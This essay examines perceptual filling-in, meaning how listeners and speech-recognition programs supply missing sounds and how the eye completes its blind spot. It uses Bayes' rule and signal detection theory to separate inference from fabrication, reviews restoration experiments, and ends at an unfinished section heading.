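# Filling in missing perceptual evidence: when it is inference and when it is fabrication

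## How expectation and evidence combine

Filling in means producing content for a missing or degraded part of an input. People do it whenever they follow a conversation in a noisy room, and programs that turn sound or images into text do it too. The content has to come from what remains of the input and from knowledge of what usually occurs in similar contexts.

The mix of expectation and evidence varies a great deal. Warren and Sherman (1974), in *Phonemic restorations based on subsequent context*, describe experiments in which a cough replaced the "s" in the word "legislatures". Listeners took the sentence to be intact and believed they had heard the missing sound clearly, an effect psychologists call phonemic restoration. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, ran OpenAI's speech recognition program Whisper on 42 clips of room tone, the faint background noise of a room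 in which nobody speaks. The large-v3 version wrote words for 61.9% of the clips, although the correct transcript of each is empty. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, report that Whisper's most common output for audio without speech is "thank you".

The listener and the program both produced something that was not in the sound, but the listener had the rest of the word and a whole sentence to go on, while the program had no speech at all. We can use a little probability theory to work out how much that difference matters.

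### The odds form of Bayes' rule

The rule goes back to Thomas Bayes, a British cleric whose essay on it was published after his death. It relates three quantities. The prior is how probable each possibility was before anyone considered the input. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the input is under one possibility than under another. The posterior is how probable each possibility is after combining the prior with the evidence, which here means only what the input itself contributes.

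For two competing possibilities A and B and an input E, the rule is simplest in odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

P(A given E) / P(B given E) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(E given A) / P(E given B)]

The posterior probability of A equals P(A) × P(E given A) / P(E), and the same holds for B. Dividing the first by the second gives the odds of A against B and cancels P(E), the overall probability of the input. The input therefore affects these odds only through how much better A predicts it than B does. If A and B are the only possibilities, odds of 9 to 1 mean that A has a probability of 90%.

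Suppose two people in a kitchen are talking about oranges, and a cough covers the start of a word so that only "-eel" comes through. For simplicity, the word can only be "peel" or "wheel". Given the conversation, "peel" is nine times as probable as "wheel", so the prior odds are 9 to 1.

Suppose a faint trace of the first consonant survives the cough, and a trace like this turns up in 30% of cases when a speaker says "wheel" and 10% of cases when a speaker says "peel". The sound then favours "wheel" by 3 to 1, which is a likelihood ratio of 1/3 for "peel". Multiplying the earlier odds of 9 to 1 for "peel" by 1/3 gives 3 to 1, or 75%. The listener should still choose "peel", but with less confidence than before. A clearer trace might favour "wheel" by 30 to 1. The odds for "peel" would then fall to 9 to 30, or 23%, and the listener should switch to "wheel".

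If the cough covers the consonant completely, the listener would be equally likely to hear the same sound whichever word the speaker used. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the probability of "peel" stays the same as it was based on the conversation alone.

| Remaining sound | Likelihood ratio for "peel" | Posterior odds for "peel" | Probability of "peel" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours "wheel" 3 to 1 | 1/3 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
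| Favours "wheel" 30 to 1 | 1/30 | 3 to 10 | 23% |
| Gone | 1 | 9 to 1 | 90% |

In the last row, the listener who heard none of the consonant is the most confident in "peel". That confidence is justified, because no sound arrived to change the expectation. But "I heard peel" then adds nothing to what anyone following the conversation already expected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) distinguishes total evidence, which is everything that bears on a hypothesis, from incremental evidence, which is what a particular input adds. A high probability can reflect a lot of total evidence, and an input that leaves the probability unchanged is irrelevant to the hypothesis.

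Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

In base-10 log odds, the conversation about oranges contributes +0.95 towards "peel". The faint trace contributes −0.48, the clearer one −1.48, and a consonant that has vanished contributes 0. Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an online explainer, recommends this form mainly because it makes the strength of evidence easier to grasp.

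The additive form also lets researchers test whether a real system weights evidence correctly. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, gave four AI models a text passage and an image that supported different answers to the same question. They treated each model's log-odds between the two answers as the sum of its prior, the evidence from the passage and the evidence from the image. The plain sum predicted the models' preferences only moderately well. The fit improved for all four when each kind of evidence had its own multiplier, which means the models gave the passage or the image more or less weight than the rule prescribes. In the kitchen example, a listener who gave the clear trace only half its weight would put "peel" at 62% instead of 23%, and would keep reporting "peel" despite good evidence for "wheel".

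Listeners don't have to do this arithmetic themselves. *Interaction in Spoken Word Recognition Models* (2018) notes that many studies have found human cognition to approximate Bayesian inference, but considers it unlikely that the brain literally calculates Bayes' theorem. This section uses the theorem as a standard of comparison. The theorem also matches a pattern built into several models of speech perception, in which context plays a larger part when the sound is ambiguous. *Rational speech comprehension* (2022) describes this pattern for one of those models.

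### Three questions about filled-in content

People often call any wrong output of this kind a hallucination. This obscures three questions that the arithmetic separates: whether there was any evidence, whether the prior was right for the situation, and whether the listener or program presented the result as perceived or as inferred.

Whether a recording provides evidence depends on which possibilities one compares. The clip of room tone barely helps distinguish "thank you" from "see you tomorrow", since neither sentence would normally leave a recording like that, but it is strong evidence that nobody spoke. If speech goes missing from a recording once in a thousand times, perhaps through a faulty microphone, and an empty room nearly always yields a clip like this one, the likelihood ratio is about 1,000 to 1 for "nobody spoke". Even a program that starts with a justified 99% probability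 of speech should lower it to about 9% for this clip. A cough in place of a "p" is much weaker evidence that the sound was absent, because the cough could have hidden it.

A program that only ranks candidate sentences against one another will miss this. Zolkepli similarly argues that when acoustic evidence is weak or absent, Whisper's prior takes over, and the program keeps writing fluent text because it was trained to do so.

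Relying on a prior is reasonable when it fits the situation, but a prior that fits one setting can mislead in another. In *Active listening*, a simulation study of speech recognition, removing the prior constraints made a synthetic listener more likely to infer words that nobody had spoken and to miss words that somebody had. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Bayes' Theorem* gives an example of how much the prior can affect a conclusion. A drug test detects 95% of heroin users and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else, a likelihood ratio of 9.5. In a population where 3% use heroin, a person who tests positive has a 22.7% probability of being a user. In a group where half use heroin, the same result on the same test raises that probability to about 90%.

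Listeners also use expectation to fill in missing speech sounds. *Lasting effects of the COVID-19 pandemic on language processing* (2022) gives the example of a word that could be "mask" or "task" because noise has hidden its first sound. Both are ordinary words that fit the remaining sound, so the listener relies on experience and the topic of conversation to choose between them. Whisper's second most common output for audio without speech is "thanks for watching", which Barański and colleagues trace to its training on video transcriptions. Expecting that phrase may be sensible at the end of an online video, but not during a pause in a doctor's dictation.

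A probability alone does not show whether a listener or program perceived the result or inferred it. One listener misses the sound but reaches 90% for "peel" because the conversation favoured it 9 to 1. Another comes in halfway, with no idea what the conversation is about, and reaches 90% after catching a consonant that favours "peel" 9 to 1. Both may say "I heard peel", but only the second is reporting something about the sound.

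Suppose the speaker did say "peel". Both listeners are then right about the word, but the first has still given a false account of how they knew it. "I heard" implies that the consonant reached their ear, when it didn't and they guessed it.

This matters in practice because other people act on the stated source. A third person who followed the same conversation also starts at 9 to 1. If they take the first listener's "I heard peel" as fresh acoustic evidence worth another 9 to 1, they arrive at 81 to 1, or nearly 99%. The correct figure is still 90%, because the first listener's report reflects the conversation, which the third person has already counted. They will be wrong about eight times as often as they expect.

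One remedy would be for witnesses to report only the likelihood ratio and leave the prior to whoever receives the report. Some statisticians take a very similar view of scientific evidence. The biostatistician Richard Royall, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Bayes' theorem, argued that a scientific account of evidence should rest on likelihoods and leave out priors, since people with different priors can still agree about what the data support. The entry objects that likelihoods are often hard to establish objectively. Human listeners face a more basic obstacle, because they may be unable to tell the prior's contribution from that of the evidence. Warren and Sherman concluded that a restored speech sound is perceptually indistinguishable from one that is really there. A listener who says "I heard it" can therefore be describing the experience sincerely and still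 be wrong about the recording.

### Calibration and a working definition of fabrication

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the statement is right. If a well-calibrated listener says they are 90% sure of each of a hundred words, they should have heard about ninety of them correctly.

The kitchen listener can be perfectly calibrated without hearing a single consonant, by saying "90%" every time, as long as conversations of that kind favour the expected word 9 to 1. Detecting whether the listener used the sound requires a second measure, resolution, which is how much a judge's confidence differs between cases that turn out differently. Counting correct answers is not enough either. *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (2025), which tested language models with methods from the study of human perception, reports that some highly accurate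 models still failed to adopt robust strategies for combining information.

A provisional definition of fabrication is presenting content as perceived or recorded when the input did not support it. The kitchen example shows two problems with this definition. First, it can be unclear what counts as support. When the consonant is gone, the input supports "peel" no more than "wheel", and the case looks straightforward. But when a faint trace of the consonant favours "wheel" 3 to 1, "peel" is still the better answer at 75%, and it is unclear whether the input supports someone who then says "I heard peel". Second, it is unclear how much of the scene counts as input. The listener also heard the conversation about oranges, which could belong to either the input or the prior, and the calculation cannot settle which because it gives the same result either way.

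The other difficulty is with the word "presenting". In everyday use, "fabricate" suggests an intention to deceive, but the definition doesn't require one. It would apply equally to a witness who makes up a word, a listener who sincerely hears a word that was never there, and a program whose output format has no way to mark a guess.

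## Speech sounds that listeners hear although they were removed

In *Perceptual Restoration of Missing Speech Sounds*, Warren (1970) took a recording of the sentence "The state governors met with their respective legislatures convening in the capital city." He cut out the first "s" in "legislatures", along with parts of the neighbouring sounds that might have identified it, and spliced a cough into the 120-millisecond gap. Twenty psychology students listened through headphones, knowing that they would hear a cough. Afterwards, each received a typed copy of the sentence, circled the place where the cough had occurred, and said whether it had completely replaced the sounds there.

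Nineteen of the twenty students said that every speech sound was present. The other thought one was missing but picked the wrong one. Nobody located the cough correctly. Half the students circled a position outside the word "legislatures", and the median error was five speech sounds. Graduate students and staff who knew that Warren had replaced the "s" with a cough still heard the "s" as distinctly as the real sounds around it.

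Warren repeated the test on twenty other students with a 1,000-hertz tone instead of the cough. All twenty reported that every speech sound was present, and again none located the tone correctly, although the median error fell to three phonemes. Unlike coughs, pure tones are rarely heard over conversation, so the effect does not seem to depend on practice with a particular kind of interruption.

The illusion depended on another sound filling the gap. When Warren left the gap silent, listeners noticed it, located it correctly and did not hear the missing "s".

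### Why a cough works better than silence

Knowledge of English gives listeners equally strong reason to expect an "s" in both cases, since no other sound in that position makes a word, but the acoustic evidence differs. A cough is a masker, a sound that could have hidden the "s" if the speaker had pronounced it. Silence could not have hidden it, so silence is strong evidence that the "s" was absent. Warren similarly argued that a listener can learn nothing about what the speaker did from an outside noise, while a silence would normally come from the speaker, and listeners need to register silences accurately to understand speech.

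The 1970 paper gives no figures for the silent gap. Warren and Obusek (1971), in *Speech perception and phonemic restorations*, supplied them with 180 students in nine groups of twenty. Each group heard one version of the same sentence four times and judged after each hearing whether the interruption had replaced any speech sound. The percentages who thought it had replaced nothing were:

| In place of the "s" | 1st hearing | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
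|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cough | 95% | 70% | 80% | 95% |
| Loud tone | 100% | 95% | 85% | 95% |
| Silence | 65% | 35% | 35% | 30% |

On first hearing, 13 of the 20 listeners in the silence group thought that nothing was missing, so the usual summary, that people restore a sound behind a cough but notice a silence, is too simple. The groups differed most clearly with repetition, which helped listeners detect the silence but did little for the other groups. Over four hearings, the silence group gave 24 fully correct answers out of 80, while the seven groups who heard a cough, tone or buzz in place of speech gave one correct answer out of 560. One of these seven groups knew from the start that a cough had replaced part of the sentence, but none of its members could say where.

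Warren and Obusek compared this to a printed page on which readers could detect an erased letter. If an opaque ink blot covered the letter instead, readers would still see the letter, and the blot would look like a transparent smear somewhere else in the text. People do not see print this way, and vision has its own rules for filling in gaps.

According to Warren and Sherman, a masker also needs to be louder than the sound it might be hiding, contain suitable frequencies and last about as long. They add that changing the length of the noise can change which phoneme listeners restore in an ambiguous sentence. Audible signs of an interruption also weaken restoration. Başkent (2012), in *Effect of Speech Degradation on Top-Down Repair*, cites earlier work in which she and her colleagues faded the speech out and in around each burst of noise. Listeners then found the speech less continuous and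 understood less of it.

In these early experiments, listeners had to say whether the cough had replaced the sounds they had circled. This was a weak test, because someone who circled the wrong place and answered "no" was right about that place, whether or not they had heard an "s" in "legislatures". The typed sentence also included the missing letter, so listeners had read the complete word before they answered.

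### Context that comes after the missing sound

A listener has already heard most of what is needed to identify the "s" in "legislatures" when the cough replaces it. Warren and Sherman wanted to know whether listeners could also use context that comes after the missing sound. They wrote sentences such as "George waited for the delivery of his new color TV" and "George waited for the deliberation of the indecisive jury". These are identical up to the "v" or "b", so listeners can tell which sound belongs there only from what follows.

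Speakers shape each sound partly in anticipation of the next one, so the "i" before a "v" carries traces of the "v". To keep such traces from helping listeners, the speaker deliberately said "delibery" for "delivery" and "sandwagon" for "bandwagon", and the experimenters then cut out the wrong sound. Any acoustic traces that survived pointed away from the right word.

Three groups of twenty listeners heard seven such sentences three times each, for 420 judgments per group. The group that heard a burst of noise in the gap located the gap correctly 118 times. A group that knew the noise had replaced speech did no better, with 108 correct, while the group that heard silent gaps got 182 correct. Experimenters and colleagues who knew the design heard the "b" of "bandwagon" like everyone else, and nobody reported the "s" that the speaker had produced.

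A better-known result concerns words that have lost their first sound. Textbooks usually illustrate it with the fragment "-eel", which listeners are said to hear as "wheel", "heel", "peel" or "meal" depending on whether the sentence ends with an axle, a shoe, an orange or a table. Warren's 1970 paper describes a version in which listeners heard a cough followed by "-ite" as "bite" or "fight" when the sentence was about snarling dogs. This came from an unpublished study by Gary Sherman. Warren and Obusek's 1971 paper mentions preliminary experiments by Sherman, and the 1974 paper relies on his unpublished master's thesis for its claim that the deciding context can come two or three words after the gap, or even later. None of the three papers gives the number of participants in this work or how often they heard each word.

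Later experiments have strengthened the evidence for the basic idea. In 1991 Cynthia Connine and colleagues used a sound halfway between "d" and "t" in sentences like "When the ?ent in the fender was noticed, we sold the car", and found that the later word influenced whether listeners reported "dent" or "tent". Others have since replaced the first sound with noise, and some have found an influence from words as many as 35 syllables away. Bushong and Jaeger (2019) argue that the usual design may substantially underestimate the effect, because it breaks the link between sound and context. In ordinary speech a clear "t" goes with a sentence about tents, but in these experiments it is just as likely to occur in a sentence about a fender.

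Good evidence shows that later context changes which word people report. The evidence is weaker that they hear the missing consonant as clearly as a real one, because a listener choosing between "dent" and "tent" can use the later word "fender" to decide without hearing anything differently.

### Separating what people hear from what they are willing to say

In 1981, the psychologist Arthur G. Samuel published a method for testing whether listeners can tell a speech sound covered by noise from one replaced by it. He made two versions of each test word. In the "added" version, noise plays over the intact speech sound. In the "replaced" version, noise takes the place of the speech sound. The listener hears one version at a time and says which it is. An online demonstration called *Phonemic Restoration* lets readers try this with the "l" in "battle".

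If listeners restore the "l" completely, the replaced version will sound just like the added version. If they restore nothing, the two should be easy to tell apart.

Counting how often people call a replaced word intact is not enough, since some people may simply be reluctant to say that a sound is missing. Signal detection theory, which engineers first developed for radar, deals with this by using the answers to both versions. The hit rate is how often the listener says "replaced" when the sound is gone. The false alarm rate is how often they say "replaced" when it is there. The function z converts each rate into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about +1 and 16% about −1. Two measures follow:

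sensitivity: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

response bias: c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

A d′ of 0 means that the listener cannot tell the versions apart. A positive c means that the listener leans towards calling everything intact. Suppose a listener judges 100 replaced and 100 added words in each of three settings:

| Setting | "Replaced" when the sound is gone | "Replaced" when the sound is there | d′ | c |
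|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 69 | 31 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Reluctant to say "replaced" | 50 | 16 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Versions sound alike | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

In the neutral setting, z(0.69) is 0.496 and z(0.31) is −0.496, so d′, their difference, is 0.99. In both other settings, the listener accepts half of the damaged words as intact, so an experiment with only replaced words, like Warren's, would find the same amount of restoration in each. The false alarms show that the reluctant listener can still tell the versions apart as well as before, while the listener in the last row can no longer tell them apart at all.

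Samuel found that listeners were less sensitive to the difference between the versions when the noise resembled the missing phoneme, which he took as a sign of stronger restoration. Sensitivity was also lower for real words than for invented words that followed the rules of English pronunciation, and it fell further when he primed listeners to expect the word. The meaning of the surrounding sentence mainly changed the bias, making listeners more inclined to call a word intact. Samuel concluded that knowledge of words affects perception itself, while sentence context affects a decision the listener makes afterwards.

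The second half of that conclusion is open to doubt. A prior adds the same amount to the log odds of "intact" whether the sound is there or not, so it shifts c and leaves d′ unchanged. We should expect this from any context that listeners combine with the evidence according to Bayes' rule, and they could do so while hearing the word or while choosing an answer. If a sentence made both versions sound somewhat more complete, the result would look like a change of bias. A shift in c therefore can't show that the context acted at the response stage, although the term "response bias" suggests that it did.

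A drop in d′ is more informative. Noise on top of an "l" and noise alone are different sounds, and a listener with low sensitivity has lost some of the information that separates them. An ideal listener who only added a prior would keep that information. Some researchers disagree with Samuel's reading here too. They hold that word knowledge doesn't affect the ear's analysis of the sound, and that listeners combine the two only when they have to judge which phoneme was there.

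There is also a dispute about the noise. Bashford, Warren and Brown (1994) pointed out that several studies, including a later one by Samuel, used noise whose loudness rose and fell with that of the speech it replaced. Such noise may reveal something about the missing sound. *Influences of auditory object formation on phonemic restoration* (Shinn-Cunningham and Wang, 2008) showed that this concern is realistic. The experimenters removed half of each sentence in short stretches and filled the gaps with noise. Listeners understood more words when the noise followed the loudness of the missing speech than when it was steady, even though they all described the fluctuation as part of the noise. This advantage disappeared when the noise seemed to come from the right while the speech stayed in the centre. Only nine people took part in the two experiments, but the result means that a "replaced" sound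 is not always completely absent. Information left in the noise would lower d′ in general, but it could explain the difference between real and invented words only if it helped more in real words.

Samuel later tested whether word knowledge changes what listeners hear or only their final judgment, without asking them about the restored sound. After hearing a consonant many times, people become less likely to identify an unclear sound as that consonant. Samuel found this aftereffect even for consonants that listeners heard only because of the surrounding word, which is hard to explain if word knowledge affects only the final judgment.

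### Recordings from the surface of the brain

Leonard, Baud and colleagues (2016), in *Perceptual restoration of masked speech in human cortex*, looked for the restored sound in brain activity. They studied five patients who had electrodes on the surface of the brain so that doctors could locate the source of their seizures. The patients listened to pairs of words that differ in one sound, such as "faster" and "factor", and to a version with noise in place of that sound. For four word pairs, a patient heard the same noisy recording sometimes as one word and sometimes as the other, each on at least a quarter of the trials. Any difference in brain activity between those trials cannot come from the recording.

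Some electrodes over the superior temporal gyrus, an area of auditory cortex that distinguishes speech sounds, recorded more activity for a real "s" than for a real "k". At one of these sites, activity after the noise was higher when the patient reported "faster" than when they reported "factor", and it closely matched the response to the real sound in each case. Across electrodes, the effect was strongest about 150 milliseconds after the critical sound began. The researchers used the activity to reconstruct the frequencies of what the patient had heard. The reconstruction from a noisy trial correlated at 0.58 with the reconstruction of the word the patient reported and at 0.37 with that of the other word.

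Brain activity recorded before the noise began allowed a program to predict, better than chance, which word the patient would report. Electrodes over the left frontal cortex contributed more to this prediction on noisy trials than on clear ones. Recent experience also had an effect: on about 76% of trials with single words, patients heard the noisy version as whichever word of the pair they had heard most recently.

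Leonard and colleagues consider their results inconsistent with the view that restoration happens in a decision after perception. The timing supports them, since activity in auditory cortex differed about as early as it does for real sounds. But the finding about the left frontal cortex comes from only two of the five patients, because the others had no electrodes on the left side of the brain. In a few cases patients restored a sound although the earlier activity had predicted almost nothing, which suggests that such a bias may help restoration without being necessary for it. The study also compared only trials on which patients heard one complete word or the other. This shows how activity differs between a restored "s" and a restored "k", but it cannot show what makes a listener hear a sound as present, because there were no trials on which patients noticed that the sound was missing.

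### How experience changes what listeners restore

If word knowledge acts as a prior, the sounds people restore should change when their experience of language changes. The COVID-19 pandemic made it possible to test this, because words like "mask" and "lockdown" became much more common within weeks. *Lasting effects of the COVID-19 pandemic on language processing* reports four online experiments run between April 2020 and February 2021, with usable data from 899 people in the United States.

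Each recording began as an ordinary word such as "task", which differs from the pandemic word "mask" only in its first sound. The researchers replaced the "t" with noise or a cough, and participants typed the word they thought they had heard. A control pair, "map" and "tap", also differed only in an initial "m" or "t", but neither word was related to the pandemic. In a large collection of online news, the pandemic words were about as frequent as the others in 2019 but much more frequent in 2020.

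Participants restored the pandemic word 3.68 times as often as the matching control word. The effect remained in February 2021. Across 51 word pairs, restorations correlated modestly (0.33) with the size of the change in usage. Participants who guessed that the study was about the pandemic showed the same pattern as those who did not, which makes it less likely that they were trying to give the expected answers.

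The choice of masker also mattered. Listeners reported pandemic words 1.44 times as often after a cough as after plain noise, while control words showed practically no change. In the kitchen example, the cough gave the listener no information about the missing consonant. Here, its association with the pandemic pushed listeners towards "mask", although the researchers had inserted the cough and it had no connection with what the speaker said.

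The researchers discarded 62% of all responses because they matched neither of the two words being compared, and 39% of all responses even conflicted with the audible part of the word, such as "mast" for "-ask". The study had no group of listeners from before the pandemic, so the claim that restorations changed depends on the control words and on the match in word frequency for 2019.

Every recording in the experiment came from the other word in the pair, so anyone who typed "mask" was wrong about what the speaker had said. Expecting "mask" was reasonable in everyday conversation in 2020, but the better listeners' expectations matched such conversation, the more often they would make this mistake.

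### When restoration helps and when it misleads

To test whether restoration helps people understand speech, researchers cut many gaps into a sentence and count how many words listeners get right. Filling the gaps with noise usually raises the score, although the noise adds no speech. This may be partly because sudden silences are misleading. Başkent cites a proposal that interruptions create false starts and stops in the speech, and that loud noise makes these inaudible. On that view, the noise helps by removing false cues, so listeners' expectations about the missing speech rest on better evidence.

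The benefit of filling the gaps with noise varies a good deal with the speech material. Srinivasan, O'Neill and Patro (2026), in *Effects of Stimulus Complexity on the Phonemic Restoration Effect*, removed half of the speech from five sets of recordings and played them to 25 young adults with normal hearing. For three of the sets, listeners chose their answers, such as "Echo five", from a short list. For the other two, they repeated unrestricted sentences. Noise in the gaps improved scores for all five sets. It accounted for an estimated 6% of the variation in scores for the simplest material, and 51% and 58% for the two sets of unrestricted sentences.

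This doesn't necessarily mean that people restore less in simple material, because scores there were already high with silent gaps, which left little room for improvement, and the answer formats differed. One set of free sentences gained more from noise with two interruptions per second and the other with three, but both interactions were small. In one of the sets, accuracy was lowest for the second keyword and highest for the fifth, which fits with listeners doing better once some context has built up.

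Restoration also needs a reasonably good signal around the gap. Başkent tested 16 young Dutch listeners on everyday sentences with regular interruptions. When the speech was otherwise clear, filling the gaps with noise raised the share of words they got right by 9 percentage points. She then simulated a cochlear implant, which stimulates the hearing nerve electrically and transmits much less detail than a healthy ear. At a level of detail similar to what most implant users have, the noise gave no significant benefit. The people who most need help in noisy places may therefore benefit least from using their expectations to fill in missing speech. Room acoustics also matter. Srinivasan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in a simulated echoing room, where listeners understood more with silent gaps than with noise, probably because echoes of the speech already filled the silences.

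In daily life, doors slam and people cough regardless of what a speaker is saying, and the speaker nearly always produces the sound that the noise covers. A listener who hears an intact word behind the noise is therefore usually right about both the sound and the word. Warren's students applied the same expectation to a tape from which he had deliberately cut the "s" exactly where the cough began.

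Outside the laboratory, the expectation fails more often when the speaker says something unusual. If a speaker says "sandwagon" during a burst of laughter, a guest who hears "bandwagon" has still understood them, but a researcher collecting slips of the tongue has missed one. Names are also risky because context often does little to narrow them down, and so are unclear recordings for which someone has already suggested a transcript.

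Listeners get little warning that they are filling in a missing sound. Leonard and colleagues used six pilot listeners to choose word pairs that drew high confidence ratings and, where possible, noise that could be heard as either word. Each time, a listener heard one word or the other and never a mixture, so hearing a clear "faster" gave no hint that the same sound might come across as "factor" a minute later. Even after three hearings, and during a fourth with the printed sentence in front of them, Warren and Obusek's listeners could not accurately place the cough. To make sure that the "s" was gone, Warren had to pull the tape slowly past the playback head and check a spectrogram, a picture of the frequencies in the recording.

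## The blind spot and the trust placed in filled-in vision

Each eye has a blind spot, a permanent gap in its view, because the optic nerve leaves the eye through a patch of the retina that has no light-sensitive cells. *Understanding human perception by human-made illusions* gives a simple way to find it. The viewer draws a cross on white paper and a black disc, about a centimetre wide, 11 centimetres to its right. With the left eye closed, the viewer looks at the cross from about 40 centimetres away and slowly moves their head until the disc vanishes.

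Ehinger, Häusser and colleagues (2017), in *Humans treat unreliable filled-in percepts as more real than veridical ones*, measured the blind spot in about a hundred people. It lay nearly 16 degrees to the side of the point they were looking at and was almost 5 degrees across, wide enough to hide a coin 40 centimetres away.

People who make the disc vanish see white paper in its place, not a hole. The eye sends the same signals whether the blind spot covers a disc or blank paper, so the likelihood ratio between the two is 1. The white comes from the expectation that surfaces continue, which the surroundings have to support. *Finding out about filling-in* (Pessoa, Thompson and Noë, 1998) describes experiments by Kawabata in which a pattern of concentric circles looked complete across the blind spot only if it had more than three circles.

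### Does the brain complete the pattern or ignore the gap?

Psychologists often say that the brain "fills in" the blind spot. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected to this phrase in *Filling in Versus Finding Out* (1992), where he compared two ways for a computer to store a coloured picture. It can record a colour for every point, or it can record the outline of each region with a single colour number. Both methods can represent a region as pink all over, but the second does so without handling each point separately.

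Dennett thought the brain's handling of the blind spot was more like the second method. The brain has never received information from that part of the retina, so none of its processes depend on any. If the brain has already labelled the region around the gap "plaid", the missing signals do not contradict that label.

Dennett's best-known example is a room papered with hundreds of identical portraits of Marilyn Monroe. Vision is sharp enough to tell Marilyn from a Marilyn-shaped blob only at the centre of gaze, yet a visitor sees a wall of Marilyns. Dennett was nearly certain that the brain identifies one or a few portraits and registers the rest as more of the same, without producing a detailed copy of each.

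He accepted that experiments could prove him wrong about particular cases. If the brain really represents the missing detail, that detail should have effects of its own. Pessoa and colleagues collected evidence of such effects, and two of their examples come from the blind spot itself:

- In 1992, Fiorani and colleagues recorded from cells in the primary visual cortex of anaesthetised animals, in the area that corresponds to the blind spot of one eye. With the other eye closed, some cells responded to a long bar sweeping across the blind spot but responded weakly or not at all to a bar on only one side of it.
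- In 1995, Murakami used the motion aftereffect, in which stationary dots seem to drift after a person has watched movement in the opposite direction. People watched motion that appeared to continue through the blind spot of one eye. They then experienced the aftereffect at the corresponding place in the other eye's view.

A third experiment suggests the opposite. After someone looks at tilted stripes for a while, vertical ones seem to lean in the opposite direction. Cumming and Friend found in 1980 that stripes completed across the blind spot seemed to add nothing to this effect. Pessoa and colleagues reply that completion may happen at a later stage of vision than the tilt effect. This would explain the result, but it makes the theory harder to test.

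Other evidence comes from artificial blind spots. V. S. Ramachandran and his colleagues showed people a grey square on a background of twinkling dots. After about five seconds, the square faded and the dots seemed to cover it. When the surrounding texture suddenly disappears, people see a phantom patch of it where the square had been. Morgan, McEwan and Solomon (2007), in *The Lingering Effects of an Artificial Blind Spot*, placed real texture on top of these phantoms and tested how well people could judge its contrast. The phantoms affected these judgments much as a real signal would. They also carried over to the other eye, so they must arise in the brain, not the retina.

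Replying to the 1998 review, Dennett admitted that he had not known about much of the earlier research. He also objected that an effect needing more than about 200 milliseconds cannot be part of normal vision, because the eye seldom stays still that long. This is a good objection to drawing conclusions from Ramachandran's fading squares, but it is weaker against the evidence from cells that respond as a bar crosses the blind spot. Artificial gaps are also an imperfect substitute for the blind spot. *Stronger perceptual filling-in of spatiotemporal information in the blind spot* found that people filled in the blind spot more strongly than an artificial gap of the same size at the same distance from the centre of gaze.

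The evidence now favours the view that the brain actively completes at least some patterns. But Dennett was right that an unbroken experience does not require an unbroken picture somewhere in the brain, and Pessoa and colleagues agree. The viewer cannot tell from the experience where the gap is, whether the brain supplies the missing stripes or never registers their absence.

### Choosing between a complete view and a partly inferred one

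Ehinger and colleagues tested whether people trust filled-in content less than content they can see. Participants looked at the centre of a 3D monitor while two striped patches appeared, one on each side. Shutter glasses let only one eye see each patch. A patch on the left covered the blind spot when shown to the left eye and was fully visible when shown to the right, but it appeared in the same place either way.

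Some patches were striped all the way across, and others had a small inset in the middle with stripes at right angles to the rest. The inset was about half as wide as the blind spot, so when it fell inside the blind spot, people saw continuous stripes. They had to choose the continuous patch, and when an inset was visible they did so 98.8% of the time.

In the most informative trials, one patch lay over the blind spot, the other was fully visible, and both looked continuous. Suppose one patch in ten has an inset. A fully visible patch that looks continuous is almost certainly continuous. A patch over the blind spot would look continuous with or without an inset, so its probability of being continuous stays at 90%. Anyone who took this into account would choose the visible patch.

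Participants did the opposite. In the first experiment, moving a patch into the blind spot made people about 15 percentage points more likely to choose it. Later experiments added control positions, which were also in the outer half of the eye's view but away from the blind spot:

| Experiment | Participants | Preference at the blind spot (points) | Preference at control positions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
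| 1 | 24 | 15.0 | not tested |
| 2 | 27 | 12.5 | 6.6 (above) |
| 3 | 24 | 13.2 | 2.9 (nearer the centre), 4.8 (further out) |
| 5 | 24 | 14.5 | 5.8 (above) |

The controls show that people slightly favour the outer half of each eye's view in general, but this accounts for only part of the preference. Experiment 5 also tested whether the preference arose because participants had learned that patches in the blind spot always look continuous, since nobody ever sees an inset there. To test this, the experimenters never showed an inset at the upper control position on that side either, and the preference there stayed small.

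In experiment 4, participants had to choose the patch with the inset. They now favoured the fully visible patch by 7.7 points, although only the patch on the blind spot could be hiding an inset. This rules out a simple habit of choosing the patch on the blind spot.

Ehinger and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the retina around the blind spot may be especially sensitive, and the stronger signal from there might carry over into the filled-in centre. However, the matching region of the other eye is also unusually sensitive, which should reduce the difference between the patches. The second draws on predictive coding, a theory in which the brain predicts its input and registers any mismatch. No input arrives from the blind spot, so there is no mismatch, and the filled-in stripes may seem cleaner than stripes the eye really sees. The researchers call this idea vague and speculative.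 Responses to the blind-spot patch were slightly faster, which would fit the idea, but the difference was only about 10 milliseconds in the combined data, and they had not planned that analysis.

If the second explanation is right, the paper's title overstates its results, because people may choose the cleaner-looking pattern without judging which is more real. *Filling-in of the foveal rod scotoma and confidence preference for central vision* reports overconfidence at the centre of gaze in dim light and describes the blind-spot result as overconfidence too. But Ehinger and colleagues recorded choices, not confidence ratings. They also infer from the preference that the brain must have some information about which patch came from the blind spot. A difference in how clean the patches look would produce the preference without that information.

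The sample is also a reason for caution. Of 175 recruits, 56 failed a screening test, which the researchers suspect was mostly due to inattention or perceptual problems. In experiment 2, the first 18 participants did not show a clear difference between the blind spot and the control position, so the researchers added nine more. Adding people after looking at the results makes a chance finding more likely, but experiments 3 and 5 found the same difference with sample sizes set in advance.

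The finding that people give filled-in vision no less weight is better supported than the claim that they consider it more real. Either way, they did not take into account that something could be hidden in only one of the patches.

### How people tell imagined content from perceived content

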